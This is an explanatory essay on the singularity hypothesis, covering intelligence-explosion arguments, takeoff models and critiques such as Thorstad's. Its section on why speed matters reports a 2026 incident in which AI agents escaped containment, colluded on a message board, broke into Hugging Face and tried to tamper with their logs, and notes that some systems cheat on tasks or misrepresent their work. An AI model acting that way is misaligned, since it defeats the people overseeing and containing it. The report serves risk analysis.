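# The singularity hypothesis: whether technology will bring sudden, sweeping change, and who is responsible for what follows

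## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, will grow faster and faster until it causes a break in human history. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), trace the present use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technical progress. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Most later versions concern artificial intelligence (AI), particularly AI that helps to make better AI.

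The hypothesis raises the questions of whether technology will change the world suddenly and on a vast scale, and who is responsible for what follows. Answering one does not settle the other. A sudden change might be possible but avoidable, in which case the people able to start it could decide not to, and would be responsible for the outcome if they went ahead. Change might also be unavoidable but gradual, which would give governments, firms and voters decades to steer it. Only someone who accepts technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people shape it, can treat the two as one question. On that view, a forecast of rapid change also implies that people have little choice about it. Without that assumption, a rising trend in technology shows what people have built so far but does not establish that they must keep building.

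### A quantity, accelerating growth and a break

Accounts of the singularity differ so much in their causes, dates and outcomes that Eden and colleagues asked whether the notion was coherent. They found that every account combined acceleration with discontinuity, and they used this combination to decide whether a text concerns a singularity hypothesis. Because acceleration requires something that accelerates, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), building on their work, counts three components in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history.

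Authors have measured progress by very different quantities. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams used the amount of coal that society burned, and his formulae later led him to expect a singularity by about 2025. Others have used computations per second per dollar, total economic output, or the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. Any of these can climb steeply while daily life changes little, so an author who uses one must also explain how its growth would produce sudden, sweeping change.

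Thorstad examines the best-known choice, the general intelligence of artificial agents. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones, with or without human help. Advocates of the hypothesis expect a large break. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. It is unclear what "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean, since intelligence tests have no such scale.

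*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) later added superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human level, to the features shared by every careful account. The 2012 definition had left it out because its authors thought it was implied. Eden also separates a singularity of machines from one in which people enhance their own minds. Writers often present machine superintelligence as a threat and human enhancement as a triumph, and Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on readers who mix up the two.

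A person can accept some components of the hypothesis and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration, and even superintelligence as a next step in evolution, but denies that this step would matter more than earlier ones on a cosmic scale. He is therefore a critic of the hypothesis as defined above, although he expects much of what its supporters expect.

### Good's intelligence explosion

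The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the argument behind most AI versions of the hypothesis. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) began by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intellect far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how they could control it.

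Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument does not depend on that date, because it claims only that an explosion follows if such a machine exists. He did not say how fast the explosion would be. Successive generations of machines might arrive ten years or ten minutes apart, and each gain might be larger or smaller than the one before.

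Eliezer Yudkowsky filled part of this gap in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to only ten in total, including itself, and the process would die out. If it were above one, improvements would multiply, and Yudkowsky expected them to continue at the speed of computer hardware until they reached physical limits.

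### Vinge's horizon

Good had already admitted that he could not foresee how machines designed by other machines would work. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asked in the same paper (1965). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this ignorance central to the idea. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The singularity is usually compared to a black hole, whose event horizon hides what happens inside from outside observers.

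Vinge expected the change to come from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. This could arise through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He thought progress would speed up because superhuman minds would drive the work and could create still more intelligent minds in less time. Without such minds, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. The whole change might take "the blink of an eye". Vinge could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

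He expected prediction to fail because a superior mind may differ from a human one in more than speed. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, he suggested, might still never reach a human insight. People trying to imagine what follows the singularity would be in the dog's position.

Vinge based his timing on steady improvements in computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because the hardware of the day might then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers might then find chip design too complex to automate, and hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines that never "woke up". He held that the singularity would come if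 it was possible at all, but *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005) presents it as one of several scenarios and makes it depend on continued exponential growth in hardware.

### Kurzweil's accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his argument on a trend he calls the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological change is exponential, although people intuitively expect it to continue at its present pace. According to the critical text *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he believes this law makes the singularity inevitable. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and widely that it alters human life irreversibly.

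Kurzweil's dates are the most exact of the three. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also expects people to merge with their technology, so that the growing intelligence would partly be their own. In the opening chapter of the 2005 book, available from The Kurzweil Library, he concedes that growth will remain finite, though it will look almost vertical before mid-century. He writes that the changes will appear as a rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

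The same chapter places the world near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend first becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no inherent knee. Its doubling time is constant, and where it appears to bend depends on the graph's scale. The knee can describe when people notice a trend, but it isn't evidence that the trend has changed.

A singularity defined as a period also has no sharp beginning. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said the world was now in the singularity and described one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That might fit Kurzweil's definition, but it would meet Vinge's only if superhuman intelligence had arrived and existing models of the world had stopped working.

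### Where the three versions conflict

Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from a stronger one. The stronger claims conflict with one another, but the core claims are mutually supporting: technological progress speeds up further progress, minds above the human level would make the future very strange, and such minds could improve themselves further.

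A forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. If machines overtake people well before then, the forecast covers decades in which the strongest minds are no longer human. The strong reading of Vinge implies that nobody can say anything about those decades, but the strong reading of Good implies that progress would be much faster than the old curve, so Kurzweil's later dates would be too late. Anyone who predicts a rapid climb to superintelligence is already making a claim about what lies beyond Vinge's horizon.

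The strong form of the horizon claim is also the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To predict its exact moves, a person would have to play at its level. But even a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge's paper discusses what might follow the singularity, including human extinction, so it fits a weaker form of the claim better than the strong one. Vinge also doesn't belong wholly to one school, since he based his date on a hardware trend and took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good.

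### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating growth" can mean different things. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises, and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. In the table's invented example, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after five years.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
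|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.94 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity grows by about 15 per cent every year. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, and these intervals add up to exactly ten years. Both quantities double in the first five years, so someone who measured only at the start and at year five could not tell whether the growth was exponential or hyperbolic.

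Exponential growth accelerates if it is measured by the amount added each year, but not if it is measured as a percentage. Thorstad points out that growth rates normally mean percentages, and that exponential growth can be far too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In a hyperbolic model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

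A large change need not be sudden. A thousandfold rise could take 350 years, long enough for a dozen generations to adapt their laws, schools and jobs, or 18 months, in which a legislature might not finish a single bill. Eden and colleagues found that accounts of the break in the literature vary in the same way, with its length ranging from a few hours to years. Evidence that AI will eventually transform the world therefore does not show that it will do so abruptly.

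A hyperbolic curve's finite-time singularity is the date at which it reaches infinity. This is a feature of the mathematics, not a forecast of infinite output, and at best it marks a date by which the model must have stopped describing the world. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection of a plateau near 11 billion by 2100.

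### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Writers do not use these terms consistently. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, different versions of the singularity have stressed the rate of acceleration, the feedback loop of self-improvement, or the impossibility of knowing what comes next. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Its definition of recursive self-improvement is narrower than the one given above, because a system must improve its own capacity to improve, not just its performance at a fixed task. An AI model that helps engineers write its successor's code may meet the broad definition but not the narrow one.

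"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings as well. Some authors use it to mean AI doing AI research so well that years of AI progress take months or less. Others mean growth that follows a hyperbolic curve towards infinity, which Thorstad calls the most common way to model an intelligence explosion. The difference matters because physical limits rule out infinite intelligence but not ten years of progress in one year. From here on, the term has the first meaning, with a note wherever a source uses the second.

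## The case that self-improving AI will bring sudden change

Good argued from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a few sentences and left several steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied them in *The Singularity* (2010), which divides the argument into premises that a critic could reject one at a time.

### Chalmers's argument

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
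2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine far beyond the human level.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, disinclination (people could build the machine but don't want to) and active prevention (someone stops them). A machine above the human level might also decline to build a successor, perhaps because its designers made it that way. The conclusion therefore describes what will happen if nobody decides against it and nothing goes badly wrong.

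Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to match it.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build it. If they use a method such as programming or machine learning, they should be able to extend it to produce a more intelligent machine. Chalmers accepted that brain emulation might not be extendible in this way, because a more faithful copy of a brain is only more like the original. Today's AI companies train their models with methods they keep extending, so this possible exception matters less than it did in 2010.

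The intelligence explosion would occur in the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence lead to proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers's argument does not require a single scale of intelligence. It works for any ability that amplifies itself in this way, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. He listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles, but he had no measurements of them.

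Like Good's argument, the proportionality thesis leaves the timing open. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

He treated speed separately. Suppose processors double in speed with every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are programs running on those processors, the same amount of work takes them two years, then one year, then six months, and the total approaches a limit of four years. This is hyperbolic growth. However, the calculation counts only the time designers spend thinking, and designing chips faster doesn't make a factory produce them any sooner.

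### Bostrom's model of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff, and he distinguished three speeds. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people have almost no chance to respond. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which allows some response but little time to test it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could try out policies and correct their mistakes.

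How long it takes depends on two quantities:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, which Bostrom called optimisation power. R is the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. Design effort comes from the system itself, from the project that is building it and from the rest of the world:

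O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

At first the system contributes little. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which its own efforts drive most of its improvement.

The curve described earlier, which reaches infinity after 18 months, follows from three assumptions. Outside effort stays at a constant level c, the system's own effort equals its intelligence, and resistance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I for some constant k. The equation then becomes:

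dI/dt = I(c + I) / k

The table changes one assumption at a time. Intelligence and outside effort both start at 1, and k is set so that outside effort alone would double intelligence in 18 months.

| Months since crossover | Outside effort only, resistance falls | System also contributes, resistance constant | System also contributes, resistance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.26 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
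| 12 | 1.59 | 2.17 | 3.85 |
| 17 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 25.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 3 | no finite value |

If the system helps to improve itself but improvement gets no easier, its intelligence triples in 18 months. If improvement gets easier but the system doesn't help, its intelligence doubles. In this example, runaway growth occurs only when both happen, so the case for sudden change depends heavily on whether AI becomes easier or harder to improve as it gets better.

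Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff likely because he saw reasons to expect AI to be easy to improve near the human level. A machine that learned to read with understanding could absorb the contents of the internet. Existing computers might be able to run many copies of a program as soon as someone wrote it. A single missing idea might also be holding back a system that was otherwise complete. AI companies have since used up part of the potential gain from reading the internet, because they already train their models on much of it.

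Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely because computing power is limited and a new AI model takes about three months to train. They report that even with very aggressive assumptions, a model of takeoff speeds gives a transition lasting months. They add that recent language models are arguably human-level by the standards of the older debate, yet no superintelligence has followed. These objections do not rule out Bostrom's moderate takeoff.

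### AI researchers that can be copied

Early versions of the argument were often about one program rewriting its own code. In the current version, a company trains a model that can do the work of its research staff, then runs many copies of it at once to design the next model, and no copy has to alter itself.

The argument depends largely on how big this AI workforce could be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier developers now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level at research while costing about as much to run as it does today.

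Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That is good evidence that research labour matters, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would speed up progress by as much. Losing nine-tenths of the staff would leave important experiments undone, whereas ten times as many researchers might duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips.

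This kind of feedback is not new. Engineers have long used better chips to run the tools that help them design the next ones, and no intelligence explosion followed. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. A design tool speeds up part of a process that people still carry out. As AI systems replace people in more of that process, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of it.

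### Three feedback loops

AI systems that do research could improve more than software. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and compare them by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. They call their estimates very rough.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
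|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Months to train a new model | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and chipmaking equipment | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough new chips | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

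Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and the companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they need. Training a new model causes the main delay, but engineers can improve an existing model much faster by adjusting it after training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round of progress might shorten the next.

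The estimate of a trillionfold gain in software has two parts. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning. Closing that gap would make AI as efficient at learning as the human brain, so an example of that efficiency already exists. They then add a further ten-millionfold gain beyond the brain, which has no existing example and which they treat as very uncertain.

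Chip research is harder to automate. Specialists pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, which leaves little written data for training an AI model, and researchers must run physical experiments. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. They expect about a hundredfold improvement within the current approach to chipmaking. The full millionfold gain would require chips near Landauer's limit, the physical minimum of energy for ordinary computation.

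Chip production would come last because it needs robots for mining, transport, construction and factory work, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. Once this loop is running, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, but how fast it could run is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, and therefore its total brainpower, can double in days. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, so the comparison shows only that some kind of computing machinery can reproduce quickly in nature.

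An explosion could be driven by software alone, by software and chip technology, or by all three loops. Davidson and colleagues think a software-only explosion would be the most sudden, but they give only about even odds that the software loop could keep accelerating by itself. They put the odds at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and about 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, which are among the defeaters Chalmers had in mind.

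Davidson and colleagues consider three courses of events fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip research are not enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded the chip industry.
- **Bumpy.** Software progress races ahead, then slows after about a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Another acceleration comes later from hardware.
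- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold, much of it within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and production before software progress visibly slows.

The gradual course would still transform the world if it ran to the end, but years of factory building would give people warning. Even the rapid course might improve AI's abilities less than the size of its software gains suggests. In recent years, each jump in ability like that from OpenAI's GPT-2 model to GPT-3 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so a trillionfold gain from software amounts to four such jumps. It is a matter of judgement whether four jumps within a year or two would be the break in human history that the singularity hypothesis requires.

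An explosion also doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. If replacing people with AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, ten years of progress would still fit into one. Davidson and colleagues put the maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day, though they stress that this is a theoretical limit.

### The paper of September 2026

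The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, brought this argument to a wider public. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Several work for companies that sell AI, so they have inside knowledge but also an interest in how powerful the technology appears. Tom Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not fully independent support for his earlier work.

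The argument concerns only software. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems, and the cycle repeats. An improved model can start work almost immediately, while improved hardware takes time to manufacture. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

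Part of the evidence is that AI has already begun to automate AI development. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. One system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so the result is better evidence that AI can carry a research project from idea to paper than that it can do frontier work.

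Chan and colleagues then ask whether the feedback loop could overcome the forces that would slow it, such as diminishing returns. In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, people have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. This counts against the assumption in Bostrom's example that improvement gets easier. Chan and colleagues still cite estimates for AI software that imply a tenfold increase in the pace of progress within about 18 months of full automation, if returns hold up and nothing else slows progress. They acknowledge that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

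The evidence on computing power is more evenly divided. Researchers must run experiments to test new ideas, and the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the most advanced models, although they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

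Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can quickly check. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology often depends on slower and more expensive experiments. Rapid progress in AI research might therefore produce AI that improves much faster in some subjects than in others.

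The evidence is even thinner for the remaining obstacles. Chan and colleagues have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. They rely instead on a theoretical model in which fast enough automation overcomes this obstacle, but that model includes progress in hardware as well as software. They also have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress, such as a single training run that can take three months or more.

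Present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

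Chan and colleagues' central claim is that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that existing evidence is consistent with it. This is more cautious than the press coverage might suggest. Given the stakes, it is enough to make an explosion worth preparing for, but it doesn't establish that one is likely.

### Why the speed would matter

An intelligence explosion could bring cures and new technologies forward by years or decades. Chan and colleagues also see three ways it could make advanced AI more dangerous.

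Threats might arrive faster than society could adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one recipient at a time. The gap between attack and defence might be smaller in cyber security, because AI could speed up both.

People could also lose control of AI systems. As they did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise needed to fix them. A system with harmful goals could then pass those goals to its successors or escape from the computers meant to contain it. Chan and colleagues illustrate the danger of escape with an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cyber security tests in isolation. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised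 access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. The incident shows that containment can fail at a leading developer, although it did not involve AI systems designing successors. Chan and colleagues think that, at the extreme, losing control of AI could lead to human extinction.

The third danger is that an explosion would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. These checks work only if no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this would have a reason to threaten or attack it first. Davidson and colleagues think power would be most concentrated if software alone drove the explosion, because the owner of the most chips and the best algorithms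 could pull far ahead. If the explosion also needed better chips, it would depend on suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, giving those countries some influence over it.

Chan and colleagues are also unsure about these effects. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it did in general, which would give people more time to respond. It might also speed up research on safety. Rivals might copy new abilities quickly enough to preserve some balance of power. Even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval would still take time.

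## The case that growth in machine intelligence will level off

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He denies that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. Other critics of the singularity hypothesis have often doubted that the idea of general intelligence is coherent, or denied that machines will reach the human level any time soon.

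Thorstad doesn't claim that the growth assumed by the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible, only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect it. His position softened slightly before publication. He called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the version published in *Philosophical Studies*.

### The burden of proof

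Thorstad begins with the rule that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then slow down, so he thinks a forecast of rapid growth across many orders of magnitude starts with a low probability. Showing that an intelligence explosion is possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, would not raise that probability much.

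One reply is that the claim is less extraordinary than it looks. A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, pointed to studies that find hyperbolic growth in the world economy over the very long run. If that is one of the more robust patterns in history, it is fairly ordinary to forecast that it will roughly continue. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* also finds that economics gives no good reason to dismiss the possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after AI reaches roughly human level.

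### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Anyone who relies on long-run hyperbolic growth has to deal with the population model that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. The three researchers argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at supporting itself. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation:

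dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. If k were zero, growth would be exponential. The researchers fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and the best value of k was close to 1. When k is 1, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population, and population doubles whenever the time left before the final date halves.

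The fitted population curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Briefly News' *I guess that counts* (2026). He didn't expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to get attention.

The model did well for three decades. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was ahead of the model's schedule. But growth was already too slow to stay there, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The model predicted about 200 billion people at the beginning of 2026, but TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the population at around 8.3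 billion. The United Nations now expects a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, lower than the plateau Thorstad cited, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

Two thousand years of data gave no sign that population growth was about to depart from the curve. The equation described how fast population had grown but not how people decide how many children to have. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that extends an accelerating curve without checking that the cause of the acceleration will persist.

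The failure of the long-run growth trend is weaker evidence that accelerating growth soon runs into physical limits. Population growth slowed because people had smaller families, not because the world ran out of food or space. The failure also doesn't show that AI progress will slow, since AI companies can add computers even if the population doesn't grow. The writer Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that population growth once drove technological growth, and that slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity. AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. If he is right about the past, the long-run trend alone can't make an AI explosion ordinary, because it depended on a feedback loop that has broken. Supporters of the singularity hypothesis need evidence that AI has created a new one.

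Some of that evidence has appeared since Thorstad released his working paper in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The coding and research that AI systems already do show that AI can help to improve AI. But the hypothesis also requires the gains to continue through many rounds of improvement, which a few years of progress can't show. The burden of proof still falls on anyone who predicts such prolonged growth. However, Thorstad's remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" now looks much too strong.

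### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily. Later ones are deeper and warier, so the time between catches grows from minutes to weeks. He cites three examples of the same pattern in research:

- **Drugs.** In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the United States regulator. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
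- **Farming.** Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. Each dollar therefore bought roughly half as much growth.
- **Computer chips.** Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

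Stricter safety rules could explain part of the fall in drug approvals. The chip figure is more relevant, since better hardware has been one of the main sources of AI progress.

AI systems that do research might avoid one cause of the decline. Human scientists need longer and longer to learn what earlier generations discovered, whereas a machine can hold a great deal of knowledge at once. Thorstad accepts this but argues that most of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, because once someone has made the easy discoveries, even a cleverer researcher has only hard ones left.

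The claim that research problems get harder is convincing, but it doesn't follow that progress must slow. The reader of *Summary* who cited economic history also pointed out that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes rising difficulty in its model, which still produces an intelligence explosion if research capacity grows fast enough.

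If chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times while the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. Each doubling therefore required only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. A workforce of AI systems running on those chips might double in size each time chip capacity doubled, which the human research workforce did not, and it would then grow much faster than the difficulty of its work. Whether research on AI software yields returns this high is a separate empirical question.

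Growth also depends on whether twice as many AI systems would do twice as much research. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft reply to Thorstad and other critics, Tom Davidson and a co-author assume they would. One online commenter objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between people with different training. The co-author asked him to imagine copying one talented engineer, Ava, and argued that her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more engineers would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a couple of extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

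The commenter's point matters most for the very large workforces that an intelligence explosion would involve. A million copies working on a thousand good ideas would duplicate a lot of effort. Developers could vary the copies' instructions, training and experience, but nobody knows how much variety this would produce. Rising difficulty therefore still slows progress, though this alone doesn't show that progress will level off.

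### Bottlenecks

A process with several steps can't run faster than its slowest necessary step allows. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same limit would apply to AI research. If half of the time went on experiments and training runs that nobody could shorten, perfectly automating the other half would only double the pace.

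Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, so the best existing algorithms may already be close to the best possible ones. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and electricity. AI might improve all of these, but he finds it implausible that they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

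His doubt about software is the weaker of the two. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the human brain learns far more efficiently than the first expert-level AI will, so algorithms can probably still improve a lot.

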